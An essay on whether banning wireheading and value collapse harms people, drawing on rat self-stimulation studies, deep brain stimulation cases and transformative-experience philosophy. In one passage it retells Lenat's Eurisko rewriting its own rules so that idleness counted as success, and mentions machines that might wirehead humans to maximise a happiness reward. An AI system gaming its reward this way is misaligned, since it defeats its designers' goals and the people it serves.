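# Is it a harm to forbid people to wirehead or otherwise collapse their own values?

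## What would be forbidden, and why might forbidding it be wrong?

Wireheading means producing pleasure or reward directly in the brain, bypassing the activities and events that normally cause it. Researchers did it to rats in the 1950s, with implanted electrodes, and later to human patients. A more powerful technology might one day give a person as much pleasure as she liked for life, and might also let her rewrite what she cares about. Banning its use would protect the values people have now, but might also keep some people in misery that a better-informed version of them would have chosen to end. Whether such a ban would be a harm is a question about what makes a life go well and who may judge it.

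The word "wirehead" and some of the dread attached to it come from science fiction. In Larry Niven's story "Death by Ecstasy" (1969), whose opening AbeBooks reprints, the police of 2123 find a man dead in a rented room, grinning, with a month's beard and a small black cylinder on his head, connected by a cord to a wall socket. The device is a "droud", and the dead man was a current addict. Niven is often credited with coining "wirehead" in this story. But one participant in *Origin of "Wirehead"?*, a thread on the Straight Dope message board, browsed through it and found only "current addiction", then found "wirehead" in a later Niven story, "The Defenseless Dead" (1973). Another remembered the word from William Burroughs's *Naked Lunch* (1959) but couldn't cite a page. This rather thin evidence suggests that Niven was using the word by 1973, but it is unclear who used it first.

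Wireheading, by definition, need not be fatal. In *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents*, the computer scientist Yampolskiy describes it as triggering the reward system directly instead of acting on the world in the ways that normally bring the reward. He extends the idea to counterfeiters who print money and students who hack into school computers to change their grades, since they too take the reward and skip the work. He thinks people object to wireheading because resources are scarce and wireheads contribute nothing, and he expects that objection to weaken if machines ever supply practically unlimited wealth. If those machines also kept every wirehead fed and healthy, any remaining case for a ban would have to concern the wireheads' own good or the things they would stop caring about.

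Wireheading is one form of self-modification, which means deliberately changing one's own feelings, motives or values by technical means. An implant that made a father more patient with his children would also be self-modification, although it produced no pleasure directly. People need a standard for approving some such changes and rejecting others. One candidate is a person's present values, the things she cares about now. Another is her idealised values, the things she would care about if she were better informed and had reflected longer and more clearly. Tomasik (2014), an essayist who writes about reducing suffering, lists more knowledge, more experience and more time for reflection among the ingredients of idealisation. A change has reflective endorsement if the person's approval of it survives careful, informed thought. Present and idealised values can conflict. For example, a smoker's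 present values may include the next cigarette, but his idealised values probably don't. Present values are easier to learn in practice, because we can ask a person about them but can't question her idealised self.

### Two meanings of "value collapse"

The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen uses "value collapse" for something common and fairly mild. He starts from what he calls value capture, in which a person with rich and subtle values enters a social setting that offers simplified, usually numerical versions of them, and the simplified versions take over her practical reasoning (abstract in UBC Philosophy's *Colloquia 2020*, 2020). His examples include step counts on a fitness tracker and citation rates. In his published paper on value capture, Nguyen writes that the tracker's owner gets clear feedback and a well-defined scale to compete on, and in return gives up fine control over her own values.

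Collapse, in his sense, can follow when someone takes on narrow values. She pays attention to fewer things, and so may cut herself off from experiences that could have helped her values develop. The Royal Institute of Philosophy's *Value Collapse*, an abstract for a lecture he gave in Cardiff, emphasizes closed-mindedness: a very sharply defined value looks finished, as if there were nothing more to learn about what matters.

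The question of a ban needs a stronger sense of value collapse than Nguyen's, namely a change after which a person cares about little or nothing beyond one easily satisfied thing. A student who lives for her grades has collapsed in Nguyen's sense, but she can still fail an exam, or hear from a friend that she has become dull, and either might make her wonder what she wanted from an education. Someone who has collapsed in the stronger sense has nothing to prompt such doubts, because she gets the one thing she wants without effort and doesn't care what her friends think. In Nguyen's mechanism, narrow attention shuts out evidence for wider values, and in her case it shuts out all of it.

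Wireheading need not lead to value collapse. Someone could do it for an hour on Sunday evening and go to work on Monday, and Yampolskiy mentions temporary wireheading as a possible tool for rest or training. Values can also collapse without pleasure, as they would in a man whose only remaining wish was that a certain lamp stay lit. The fear is that wireheading will lead to collapse, or that someone will choose both at once.

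### Ana and the four changes

Yampolskiy notes that writers have already suggested wireheading for people with depression. Ana, an invented patient, is forty, translates novels and is close to her brother. She has had severe depression all her life, and no treatment has helped for long. A future clinic offers her four changes.

| Change | Ana's life afterwards | Can the clinic reverse it? | Could Ana still want to reverse it? |
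|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Relief of suffering | The depression stops. She cares about the same people and work, and still grieves when there is cause. | Yes | Yes. She has all her old concerns to judge it by. |
| 2. Higher baseline mood | Good and bad news still move her, around a higher resting level. | Yes | Yes, though a contented person has less reason to ask. |
| 3. New values | She loses interest in novels and in her brother, and cares about solitary contemplation. | Yes, if it keeps a record of the old values | Possibly. She can still reason, but she starts from the new values. |
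| 4. Value collapse | She feels constant pleasure and cares for nothing else. | Perhaps, if somebody else decides to | No |

The answers about reversal are stipulations, and real techniques might not match them. Even as stipulations, they are not entirely clear-cut. Depression dulls a person's interest in things, so change 1 might give Ana back concerns that she had half lost, which would make it a small case of change 3. The obstacle to reversing change 4 is Ana's motivation, not engineering. Even if she were holding the switch that would undo it, she would have no concern left that gave her a reason to press it, and her pleasure would be a reason not to.

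The clinic could try to make change 4 safe by having it wear off after a month. Yampolskiy considers a similar safeguard for machines, in which the reward function returns to its original form after each edit. He thinks it is highly problematic because a series of temporary edits can have the same result as a permanent one. Ana's depression would return every month, so she might sign up again each time. But she would have her old concerns back whenever she decided whether to renew, which a permanent collapse would not allow.

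Ana's present values would seem to rule out change 4, and Tomasik gives the general reason. He writes a person's preferences as a weighted sum, in which her own happiness has a weight of 1 and her brother's a weight of 0.5, with further terms for friends and for ideals such as knowledge or justice. A machine that made her blissfully deluded would satisfy only the first term, so she refuses it. If somebody connected her anyway, she would be untroubled, because she would believe all was well. Similarly, in his account of agents that can rewrite their own goals, the outcome depends on whether the agent evaluates an action before or after taking it.

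His reasoning works for people who are doing tolerably well. Keep only the first two terms:

$$U = 1 \times \text{(own happiness)} + 0.5 \times \text{(brother's happiness)}$$

In a made-up example, a contented woman is at +6 and her brother is at +4, which scores 6 + 2 = 8 if his number counts half as much as hers. Suppose collapse would raise her to +10 and drop her brother, who would in effect lose a sister, to −6. By her present values that scores 10 − 3 = 7, so she declines. Ana starts at −8 with the same brother and the same weights, so she scores −8 + 2 = −6, and collapse would be an enormous improvement. But if change 1 is also available and would put both her and her brother at +5, it scores 7.5 and beats collapse. Real values have more than two terms, and adding one for her love of the work itself would make collapse look worse. Even so, if a person's present is bad enough, their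 own values can favour losing those values, particularly when nothing milder is available.

The wording of a ban therefore matters a lot. A rule against all direct alteration of mood would deny Ana changes 1 and 4, while a rule against only value collapse would leave her three of the four offers.

### The case against a ban, and the case for one

The argument that a ban does harm runs as follows.

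1. Nobody can yet judge whether a self-modification that survives careful reflection, value collapse included, is correct.
2. Idealised humans, who knew more and had thought longer, might endorse it.
3. If they would, a ban keeps people in states that they would then reject, and some of those states are severe suffering.
4. Keeping a person in a state that she would reject on reflection harms her.
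5. So the ban harms her.

Strictly speaking, the conclusion is too strong. Premise 2 says only that idealised humans *might* endorse the change, so the premises show only that the ban may harm Ana. Evidence of what idealised humans would endorse could support the stronger conclusion, but premise 1 implies that nobody has it. A defender of the argument could instead say that the ban harms Ana because it leaves her suffering, which is bad for her whatever her idealised self would think about a life of pure pleasure. That is a strong case for allowing change 1, but not yet for allowing change 4, because relief would end the suffering too. Premise 4 is also disputable, since Ana under a ban is no worse off than she was the day before.

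The opposing argument starts from the same ignorance.

1. People can correct a mistaken change only if somebody notices the mistake and cares about it.
2. Value collapse destroys Ana's values, and with them her capacity to judge the change.
3. So if collapse is a mistake, she will never notice it or correct it.
4. If the ban is a mistake, people who still have their values can notice that and lift it.
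5. While nobody can tell which of the two is the mistake, it is better to risk the one that people can correct.
6. So a society should forbid value collapse, at least for now.

Eurisko, a program Douglas Lenat built in the late 1970s to make discoveries by revising its own heuristics and goals, illustrates premises 2 and 3 on a small scale. As Yampolskiy retells it, Lenat would leave the program running overnight and often find it idle in the morning. It had changed its rules so that making no errors counted for as much as making new discoveries. It could then meet its standard by doing nothing, and by the revised rules nothing had gone wrong. Lenat put the reward function where Eurisko could not alter it, which amounts to a ban. Nobody supposes that Eurisko suffered under the restriction, so the example is little help in judging whether a ban would harm Ana.

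It also points to a weakness in the argument, because Lenat did notice. If Ana alone collapses, her brother and her doctors keep their values and can still ask whether she made a mistake, although she could not give them a useful answer. The argument applies fully only if everybody collapses, or at least everybody with the power to undo it. Premise 4 has a similar fault, because a parliament can repeal a bad ban after thirty years but cannot give Ana those years back. The argument does not apply to changes 1 and 2, which leave her able to judge them, and it applies only partly to change 3.

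The two conclusions are compatible. A rule can harm someone and still be right, as a quarantine can, so accepting the second argument does not refute the first.

### Who forbids, and for how long

A ban could come from a legislature that punishes the clinic, a doctor who refuses to operate, or a religious community that shuts out anyone who went through with it. A doctor's refusal is easier to get around than a law, because finding another doctor is easier than moving to another country. Yampolskiy groups legal, social and religious rules together as "external controls" and observes that they have long restricted drug and alcohol use. An AI system could also impose the ban, for example one built to act on what humanity would want if it knew more, which is the idea behind Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal of coherent extrapolated volition. Yampolskiy also describes the reverse danger, in which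 machines rewarded for human happiness wirehead everyone because that is easier than improving the world. Forbidding machines to do this needs little defence, since the people affected didn't choose it, so the dispute is over people who ask for the change themselves.

Duration matters as much as authority. Ana would lose five years of whatever she might have gained under a five-year ban, during which researchers studied patients who had taken changes 1 and 2, and all of it under a permanent one. A permanent ban would also undercut the argument for having a ban, because premise 4 assumes that people can lift a mistaken one.

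## What happens when people control their own pleasure directly?

The experiments with rats began with a 1954 study by James Olds and Peter Milner of McGill University, which let the animals switch on electrodes in their own brains. In an account reprinted in HedWeb's *James Olds*, Olds recalls that they had planned to explore the part of the midbrain that controls sleep, and to learn whether an animal might seek out stimulation at some sites as well as avoid it at others. Their rats did seek it out, and kept pressing a lever just for a brief pulse of current to the septal area, in the forebrain. NeuWrite West's *Olds & Milner, 1954* explains that the pulses reinforced pressing about as well as natural rewards do, so Olds and Milner inferred that the stimulation was rewarding in itself.

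### Rats at the pedal

*Self-Stimulation of the Brain* (Olds, 1958) describes the experiments that followed. Each press of a pedal gave the rat at most half a second of current. A rat whose pedal delivered no current pressed it about 25 times in the first hour, because the pedal lay in front of the only opening in the box, and about five times an hour or less after that. A rewarding current raised the rate to 200 an hour or more. In one early experiment with 76 electrodes, scattered through the midbrain and forebrain, rats stimulated themselves repeatedly at 36 sites and avoided stimulation at 11. The fastest rats pressed 7,000 times an hour. One rat with an electrode in the hypothalamus, a small structure at the base of the brain, pressed more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and resumed at the same rate.

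Maze experiments suggested that the rats were seeking the current, and had not just fallen into a sort of compulsion in a small box, as Olds had considered possible. The rats' first run of each day came before any current that day could prompt them to seek more. Their average time on that run fell from over 100 seconds on the first day to about 50 on the second, 30 on the third and 12 on the fourth, so they evidently remembered what was at the end. In another test, a rat got three pulses at one lever and then had to cross an electrified grid to get three more at another. Well-fed rats put up with far more painful shocks to their feet for this than rats that had gone 24 hours without food would bear for a meal.

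Some rats do press a lever until they are exhausted, but only if the electrode is in the right place. Rats with forebrain electrodes slowed down when they had unlimited access. One with an electrode in the septal area, the region that made Olds and Milner famous, pressed 1,000 times a day whether it had access for one hour or all 24. Olds thought such animals had had enough.

Olds also found that rats ate more when he stimulated certain sites towards the side of the hypothalamus, and that those sites usually produced extremely high rates of pressing. The prevailing theory held that a reward is whatever reduces a drive, so a current that made an animal hungrier should have been unpleasant. One of his suggestions was that a single electrode might be reaching neighbouring drive and reward areas at the same time.

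### Wanting and liking

The neuroscientist Kent Berridge later distinguished two things that the word "reward" covers. Wanting is the motivation to pursue a reward, and liking is the pleasure of having it. They usually occur together, as when a hungry person smells bread and then enjoys eating it, but one can rise without the other. Berridge and his colleagues first drew the distinction from work on rats, and his *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* reviews the human evidence. L-DOPA, a medicine that produces surges of the brain chemical dopamine, does not make ordinary people rate their feelings as more pleasant. Amphetamine releases dopamine in the nucleus accumbens, part of the brain's reward system. The size of that release tracks how much people want to take more of the drug, but it poorly predicts how much they say they like it.

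Addiction may be an extreme case. Terry Robinson and Berridge argue in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* that repeated drug use increases wanting but not liking, which opens a gap between them. The gap can grow while pleasure stays the same, so the theory doesn't require addicts to enjoy the drug less over time. Some critics have thought it does, and have objected that there is little sign of such a decline. Robinson and Berridge agree that there is little sign of one.

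If they are right, some of Olds's rats may have pressed because each pulse made them want another, whether or not they enjoyed any of them. We can't tell from the pressing rates whether they did. People, too, will press for things that are plainly unpleasant. In the experiments reported in *Motivations underlying self-infliction of pain during thinking for pleasure*, participants who were meant to be enjoying their own thoughts could also give themselves electric shocks. A large majority tried all four kinds of shock on offer, and many said afterwards that they had been curious. A small fraction in each experiment gave themselves hundreds of shocks.

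Researchers generally have to ask people how much they like something, and *Reconceptualizing anhedonia* warns that people's ratings of their pleasure do not always agree with their behaviour. It is even harder to tell from behaviour whether people endorse their desires on reflection. A man can want to keep gambling and enjoy every hand, yet decide, when he thinks about his children, that he would rather be rid of the habit.

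### Heath's patients

Robert Heath, a psychiatrist at Tulane University, began stimulating patients' brains in the 1950s on the theory that schizophrenia was a disorder of emotion. According to *The Medial Septum as a Potential Target for Treating Brain Disorders*, his patients felt pleasure when he stimulated the septal region, but the treatment did little for their illness, and his inexperienced team had high rates of complications such as infections and seizures. In 1963 his group published a human version of the rat experiments. They put electrodes into eight structures in a 35-year-old man's brain, labelled them "rewarding" or "aversive", gave him a lever and a button, and kept changing which electrode each control switched on. *When "altering brain function" becomes "mind control"* treats this as a clear example of mind control.

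Heath later told interviewers that, unlike Olds's rats, people did not stimulate themselves constantly when they felt good, and that the current had a big effect only when they were depressed. If true, this would mean that patients were mostly pressing for relief. But it is a recollection with no counts to support it, and Heath's record gives little reason to trust his judgement of what was good for the people in his care.

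Some of his work was abusive. Proto.life's *the shocking thing about the brain* (2018) reports that he tested LSD and bulbocapnine, supposedly a brainwashing drug, on Black prisoners at the Louisiana State Penitentiary without their knowledge. The CIA allegedly paid for his research, but Mind Hacks' *Erotic self-stimulation and brain implants* (2008) found no reliable reference for this claim.

Heath also tried to make a gay man heterosexual. Scientific American's *Bizarre Brain-Implant Experiment Sought to "Cure" Homosexuality* dates the experiment to 1970, when American psychiatry's diagnostic manual still listed homosexuality as a "sexual deviation". The patient, known as B-19, was 24 and had been hospitalised repeatedly for suicidal depression. Heath stimulated pleasure sites in his brain while he watched pornography and spent time with a prostitute. B-19 had consented, but a suicidal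 man whose doctors regarded his desires as a disorder would have found it hard to refuse. Mind Hacks puts the word "success" in quotation marks when describing the study. At most, Heath showed that he could steer B-19's behaviour for a while. He did not show that B-19's desires had changed, let alone that B-19 would have approved of the change on reflection.

For nearly twenty years, professional and popular accounts of the Tulane programme were almost all admiring, and sharp public criticism began only in the early 1970s (Baumeister, 2000, *The Tulane electrical brain stimulation program*). Anyone who proposes letting people alter their own pleasure under medical supervision has to account for how long supervision failed here.

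### The woman who asked for limits

The human case that most resembles that of Olds's rats came about by accident. To relieve a 48-year-old woman's chronic pain, doctors implanted an electrode in her thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain, and gave her a dial to control the current. She soon found that it also produced erotic sensations. Portenoy, Jarden and colleagues examined her and concluded in *Compulsive thalamic self-stimulation* (1986) that deep brain stimulation could be addictive.

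She kept the current at 75 per cent of its maximum and often added short bursts at full strength, which aroused her but never led to orgasm. At her worst she did this all day, neglecting her family and her hygiene, and she developed a chronic ulcer on the fingertip she used to turn the dial. She tampered with the device to get more current out of it, although high settings brought on episodes of a racing heart. Portenoy and colleagues also recorded that during stimulation she had weakness and loss of feeling on her left side and her verbal abilities deteriorated.

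Over two years, the woman's compulsive self-stimulation came with frequent attacks of anxiety, a feeling of being detached from herself, and almost complete inactivity, according to the passage of the case report that Mind Hacks reproduces. These effects make it doubtful that her behaviour can be explained by how good the stimulation felt, as the science writer Lone Frank explains it in Nautilus' *Can You Overdose on Happiness?* She seems to have come to want the stimulation more than she liked it, although nobody measured wanting and liking separately.

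At times she begged for someone to limit her access to the stimulator, but each time she soon demanded it back. Her begging is the nearest thing in this literature to a person's considered judgement of her own wireheading, and it was unfavourable. It would be rash to generalise from her case, because she had one crude electrode, which doctors had placed for another purpose, and tens of thousands of people have since had electrodes in their brains. Similar reports occasionally appear, though. Mind Hacks mentions a 2005 case report of a man with Parkinson's disease who grew fond of a morphine-like sensation he got by switching his device on and off.

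### Two patients who asked to be happier

In ordinary deep brain stimulation, a battery under the skin sends current continuously, and a doctor sets the strength. A patient who likes the effect therefore has to ask the doctor for more, and in two well-known cases the doctor refused.

*How Happy Is Too Happy?*, a 2012 paper by Matthis Synofzik, Thomas Schlaepfer and Joseph Fins, describes one of them, which Frank retells in Nautilus. The patient was a 33-year-old German with severe obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) and generalised anxiety. Electrodes in his nucleus accumbens had helped with his symptoms. When their battery needed changing, he went to a hospital in Tübingen, where Synofzik, a neurologist, tried settings from 1 to 5 volts and asked him to rate how he felt from 1 to 10.

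| Setting | Well-being | Anxiety |
|---|---|---|
| 1 volt | about 2 | 8 |
| 2 volts | 3 | 6 |
| 3 volts | roughly normal | roughly normal |
| 4 volts | 10 | none |
| 5 volts | ecstatic, "a bit too much" | 7 |

They agreed on 3 volts. The next day, the man said that he felt fine but would like to be a "little happier" in the coming weeks. Synofzik refused. He told the patient that permanent rapture might not be healthy, and that a person should leave room for moods to rise and fall, so that good events can still feel good. The man gave in and went home at 3 volts. He later stopped coming to his check-ups, and Frank speculates that he found a more obliging doctor.

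Synofzik and his two colleagues concluded that doctors have no duty to raise stimulation beyond established therapeutic levels just because a patient wants it, and pointed out that patients don't set their own heart pacemakers either. Frank replies, reasonably, that few people understand heart rhythms but everyone is an expert on their own mood. That expertise has limits, because a small change in the settings can turn a healthy lift in mood into mania, and a manic patient may feel splendid. Yet Synofzik and his colleagues found nothing wrong in principle with using stimulation to make people happier. They objected to the lack of evidence that it does people good, the risk of serious harm, and the cost, which Frank puts at $70,000 to $120,000 for the system and the operation.

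*Health, Happiness and Human Enhancement* (Schermer, 2011) takes the other case from a newspaper interview with the psychiatrist Damiaan Denys, whose team had operated on a young woman with OCD. The stimulation did not reduce her compulsions straight away, but at one setting she suddenly felt very happy. She asked Denys to leave it there because she finally felt well. He answered that his job was to rid her of her complaints, not to make her happy, and switched the device off. He thought that doctors who granted such requests would be dealing in happiness instead of relieving suffering.

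Schermer, a medical ethicist, agrees with his decision but is not fully persuaded by his reason. Some accounts define health as the ability to achieve one's vital goals, and happiness could be one of those, so it is not obviously outside the scope of medicine. She asks instead whether the stimulation improved the woman's well-being, which she understands, following the philosopher L. W. Sumner, as authentic happiness. A person is authentically happy if she judges her life to be going well and finds it satisfying, provided that she knows its true conditions and judges by her own values. Schermer doubts that the patient would meet this standard, because a woman who knew that a current was causing her mood, and that her compulsions were as disabling as ever, would probably conclude that her life had not really improved.

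This is a prediction about the patient, and the little that Denys reports about her doesn't support it. She knew about the electrodes, presumably knew that she still had her compulsions, and asked him to leave the setting alone. Schermer does make an exception for a well-informed patient who has tried every alternative and still judges that her life goes better with the current on. In that case, Schermer accepts that her life would be better, and that a doctor who insisted on realistic misery might be paternalistic.

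Schermer also considers whether a request made under stimulation can count as the patient's own. She thinks it can if the patient understands how the change came about and identifies with it afterwards, though she notes that other writers require the patient's approval beforehand. In her view, even a fully autonomous request would not oblige a doctor to act on it, because respect for autonomy protects patients from unwanted treatment but does not entitle them to any treatment they want.

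When Denys switched the device off, he could still hope to find a setting that would relieve the woman's compulsions. Ana's treatments have all failed, so her case is closer to Schermer's exception than to that of Denys's patient.

### Does stimulation change what people value?

The New York Review of Books describes Mr B, a 59-year-old Dutchman who had lived with severe OCD for forty years when surgeons put electrodes in his nucleus accumbens. After about six weeks, he could resist his compulsions better and his panic had gone. He had also developed a passion for Johnny Cash's music, but it disappeared when the device was off.

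Stories like his have made many ethicists worry that deep brain stimulation alters personality and values, but the evidence is weak. *Evidence-Based Neuroethics, Deep Brain Stimulation and Personality* (Pugh, Pycroft and colleagues, 2018) discusses a review of it by Frédéric Gilbert and colleagues. Only 12.5 per cent of first-hand primary studies offered significant evidence of a link, and the eight primary studies that investigated such changes all lacked a control group. Interviews can sound more alarming. In one set by Gilbert, 8 of 17 patients reported a change in how they saw themselves, and one had lost all interest in painting and could not get it back by trying. But a patient who notices a change can't tell what caused it. Pugh and colleagues accept that such changes are real but relatively rare.

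They also explain why better trials might not show what causes a patient to change. The current could change him directly, or he could change because his illness has lifted. Doctors can compare the same patient with the device on and off. If he changed with it on but got no better, the current would be the likely cause. If he got better without changing, recovery alone would seem a poor explanation. But recovery and change usually appear and disappear together, as they did in Mr B, so both explanations fit. To choose between them, researchers would need a comparison group who had recovered just as much by other means, and such people are scarce because doctors mostly use deep brain stimulation when everything else has failed.

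The cause of Mr B's new taste matters a good deal for forecasting what a better technology would do, though Pugh and colleagues think it matters less than whether the change is bad. A more precise electrode would prevent the change if it came from current spilling into neighbouring tissue, but no electrode would prevent it if it came from being well for the first time in forty years. In that case, Ana should expect even change 1, the relief of her depression, to alter some of what she cares about.

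*Current Neuroethical Perspectives on Deep Brain Stimulation and Neuromodulation for Neuropsychiatric Disorders*, a 2025 review of ten years of work on these questions, notes that surgeons could not undo a lobotomy. Patients can go back to life without deep brain stimulation, but someone has to decide to switch it off. A drug wears off between doses, so a patient who takes one regularly still spends some time without its effects. Pugh and colleagues observe that a stimulator keeps running, so the patient decides whether to continue while under its influence.

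### From electrodes to Ana's clinic

A perfected technology would avoid many of the problems in these cases. It would be cheap and wouldn't cause infections or a racing heart, so most of Synofzik's practical objections would no longer apply once somebody had studied the long-term effects. It might also raise liking without raising wanting, so Ana could enjoy her new mood without an urge to turn it up, but nobody has shown that engineers can separate the two so cleanly in people. The compulsive woman's case is therefore good evidence of what a crude device can do, but not against change 2, the higher baseline mood. People born with little pain or anxiety may be a better guide to that change.

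The work of the neurologist Helen Mayberg offers some encouragement for change 1. She treats depression by stimulating a brain area that seems to be overactive in depressed people. Her first patient, in 2003, reported a sudden calm, like noticing the first shoots of spring, which vanished when the current stopped. Mayberg told Frank that the lasting benefit came gradually and had nothing to do with euphoria. In her view, the treatment removes something bad and adds nothing. Her first published study had only six patients, so it shows that relief without euphoria is possible but not how common it is.

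Better engineering would not make it easier to assess requests that people make under stimulation, and might make it harder. The man in Tübingen could tell that 5 volts was too much because his anxiety came back. A device without side effects would give him no such warning. His doctor could switch the device off before asking what he wants, but then his illness would influence the answer.

These cases offer almost no direct evidence about change 4, value collapse, because none of the patients underwent it. Mr B still had a life outside his record collection, and the man in Tübingen wanted to be only a little happier. The woman with the dial came closest, but even she sometimes begged for someone to take it away.

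## Can people judge such a change before they have undergone it?

The man in Tübingen had already felt what 4 volts was like when he asked to be a little happier, but Ana has to decide about the clinic's offers in advance. The philosopher L. A. Paul argues that nobody can do this rationally, at least not in the usual way, when the choice involves what she calls a transformative experience. A person can learn what such an experience is like only by having it, and it also changes the values by which she judges it.

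Paul's standard example is having a first child. Paul (2019), in *Précis of “Transformative Experience”*, gives a more colourful one, in which Dracula offers, for one night only, to make you a vampire. You can tour his castles and interview his minions, but you can't find out what being a vampire is like until you are one, and by then you will care about different things.

1. The standard way to choose rationally is to give each possible outcome a value, weight it by its probability, and take the option with the highest total.
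2. Someone who is choosing by what her life would be like for her needs to know what an outcome is like before she can value it.
3. Descriptions can't teach anyone what a radically new kind of experience is like, just as they can't teach light blue to someone who has never seen colour.
4. So she cannot give that outcome a value.
5. The experience will also change her core preferences, so even a lucky guess about its value to her now might be wrong about its value to her later.
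6. So she cannot make the choice in the standard way.

Most critics dispute step 3. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience*, Elizabeth Harman argues that bringing up a much younger sibling tells you a fair amount about parenthood, and Amy Kind thinks a person with a good imagination could imagine parenthood by building on the experience of babysitting. Paul replies that anyone who already knows enough about parenthood won't find it transformative. That is reasonable, but it means we have to ask separately for each person and each change whether the change would be transformative.

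### Which of Ana's choices are transformative?

Change 1, relief of suffering, hardly raises the problem. Some of Ana's treatments worked for a while, so she has had good weeks and knows roughly what relief is like. She also knows the suffering she would be leaving. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a similar argument by Rachel McKinnon about gender transition: if a person's present situation is bad enough, she can rationally choose to leave it without knowing exactly what comes next.

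Change 2, the higher baseline mood, may be new to Ana, but she could try it for a month. Paul doesn't object to trying things that are easy to undo. Edna Ullmann-Margalit, who wrote about "big decisions" before Paul did, recommended easing into them where possible, as couples do when they live together before marrying. The clinic could raise Ana's mood in small steps and check with her at each one.

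Paul's argument applies fully to change 3, new values. A trial month wouldn't help the woman much, because by the time she reported on it she would already prefer contemplation to novels.

In change 4, value collapse, constant pleasure may be easier for Ana to imagine than parenthood, because she has felt pleasure before. But she lacks a settled point of view from which to value it, because she cares about her brother and her work now and would care about neither afterwards. In Paul's account, people change because of what they learn, as when a mother gets to know her child and comes to care about the child more than about sleep. The clinic would instead alter Ana's values directly, so she might change completely without having discovered anything.

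Paul's own solution is to choose for the sake of revelation, that is, to decide by whether you want to find out who you would become. That could be a good reason for Ana to take up contemplation, but it is a poor reason to collapse her values, because she would lose her curiosity along with everything else and no longer want to find out.

### Asking people who have done it

Ana could ask previous patients. Tom Dougherty, Sophie Horowitz and Paulina Sliwa defend this approach with the example of a mystery box. Everyone who looks inside has a good experience, but nobody can describe it to anyone else. It seems rational to look. Paul objects that a person who relies on other people's ratings isn't choosing authentically, because she hasn't assigned the values herself. This requirement seems a bit demanding, as Ana may care more about getting well than about working out for herself how valuable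 being well is.

A more serious problem is that the change itself might make people approve of it. In a talk, *The Transformative Experience*, Paul (2014) supposes that all your friends and relatives have already become vampires and tell you it is wonderful. But the bite may have distorted what they want. People would praise a change that made them like it, whether or not it was good for them.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities, shows what goes wrong:

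$$\frac{P(\text{good} \mid \text{approval})}{P(\text{bad} \mid \text{approval})} = \frac{P(\text{good})}{P(\text{bad})} \times \frac{P(\text{approval} \mid \text{good})}{P(\text{approval} \mid \text{bad})}$$

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that Ana starts at even odds on whether a change is good for people. Patients who have undergone it approve of it 80 per cent of the time if it is good for them and 20 per cent of the time if it is bad. One approving patient moves her to odds of 4 to 1 that it is good, and a second, independent one moves her to 16 to 1. But if the change collapsed patients' values so that they all approved of it whether it was good or bad for them, their approval would not be evidence either way, and even a million approving patients would leave her at even odds.

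When parents say they are happy with the change, their testimony is better evidence than the vampires', because parents can be disappointed. As Paul says, some of them find that parenthood isn't at all what they expected and that the trade-off doesn't suit them.

Collapsed patients can still tell Ana that their condition feels good. If pleasure is all that makes a life go well, that is all she needs to know. Their testimony is inadequate only if something besides pleasure matters, and people who disagree about collapse usually disagree about whether anything else does.

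With change 3, patients might be disappointed, so their approval would carry some information. But they may be poor at comparing their two lives. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science raises the possibility that transformation also destroys knowledge, leaving people unable to recall what things were like for them before. A patient might remember that she loved novels but not what was so good about them. She might also have been happy without the change. *As Judged by Themselves* (Paul and Sunstein, 2025) considers the legal standard of making people better off by their own lights, and concludes that it gives no unique answer for transformative choices because people might be happy either way.

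### The desires before and the desires after

The philosophy paper *The Desire Machine* imagines an operation that makes a person want everything that actually happens. Nothing frustrates her again, but she also has no reason to change anything, so she sinks into lethargy. She made a perfect choice if we judge it by the desires she has afterwards. But judging by the desires a person had before doesn't work well in general. People who stop wanting something usually stop pursuing it, so almost any change looks like a loss by their old desires. By that standard, children who wanted to become astronauts should never have given up on it.

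The paper's solution is that desires can fit their objects well or badly, as fear fits a tiger better than a kitten. The better a desire fits, the more satisfying it adds to a person's well-being. A woman who has come to want every injustice in the world therefore gains little from having her wish granted. This would count against collapsing one's values if wanting only pleasure fits badly with what is worth wanting. But somebody has to decide which desires fit, and the paper starts from the intuition, held by people who haven't had the operation, that it would be bad for you.

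The philosopher Richard Pettigrew takes into account a person's desires both before and after the change. His 2021 Open for Debate article, *Choosing for Changing Selves*, treats a person as a collective of past, present and future selves. The present self decides on behalf of the others, and must give some weight to the future selves who will live with the result and perhaps to past selves who made sacrifices for the present one. The value of an outcome is then a weighted combination of how these selves value it.

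Suppose that Ana has already had change 1 and is considering change 3. She rates her life as a translator at 6 out of 10 and a life of contemplation at 2. Her changed self would rate the life of contemplation at 9. Let *w* be the weight on the changed self and 1 − *w* the weight on the present one. The value of changing is

$$2(1-w) + 9w = 2 + 7w$$

If she stays as she is, the changed self never exists, and the value is simply 6.

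| Weight on the changed self | Value of changing | Value of staying | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 4.8 | 6 | Stay |
| 0.5 | 5.5 | 6 | Stay |
| 0.6 | 6.2 | 6 | Change |
| 0.7 | 6.9 | 6 | Change |

Changing scores higher than staying once the changed self's weight exceeds 4/7, or about 0.57. But suppose Ana also owes something to her twenty-year-old self, who gave up her evenings to learn Portuguese. This past self rates the translator's life at 8 and contemplation at 1, and gets a weight of 0.2. If the changed self keeps a weight of 0.6, the present self has the remaining 0.2. Changing then scores 0.2 + 0.4 + 5.4 = 6.0 and staying scores 1.6 + 4.8 = 6.4, so staying is again the better choice.

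Pettigrew's method also handles uncertainty about what the changed self will want. If other patients' records gave Ana a 70 per cent chance of rating contemplation at 9 and a 30 per cent chance of rating it at 1, she would replace the 9 with the average, 6.6. Ignoring her past self again, she would then have to give her changed self a weight of about 0.87 before changing scored higher than staying the same.

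The main objection is that nothing fixes these weights. Pettigrew admits that his constraints leave "a lot of wiggle room". They rule out ignoring Ana's changed self entirely, but they allow weights of both 0.5 and 0.6, which lead to opposite answers. Ana might be content to choose a weight for herself, but a legislature that chose one for her would be settling the question with a number that the constraints don't determine.

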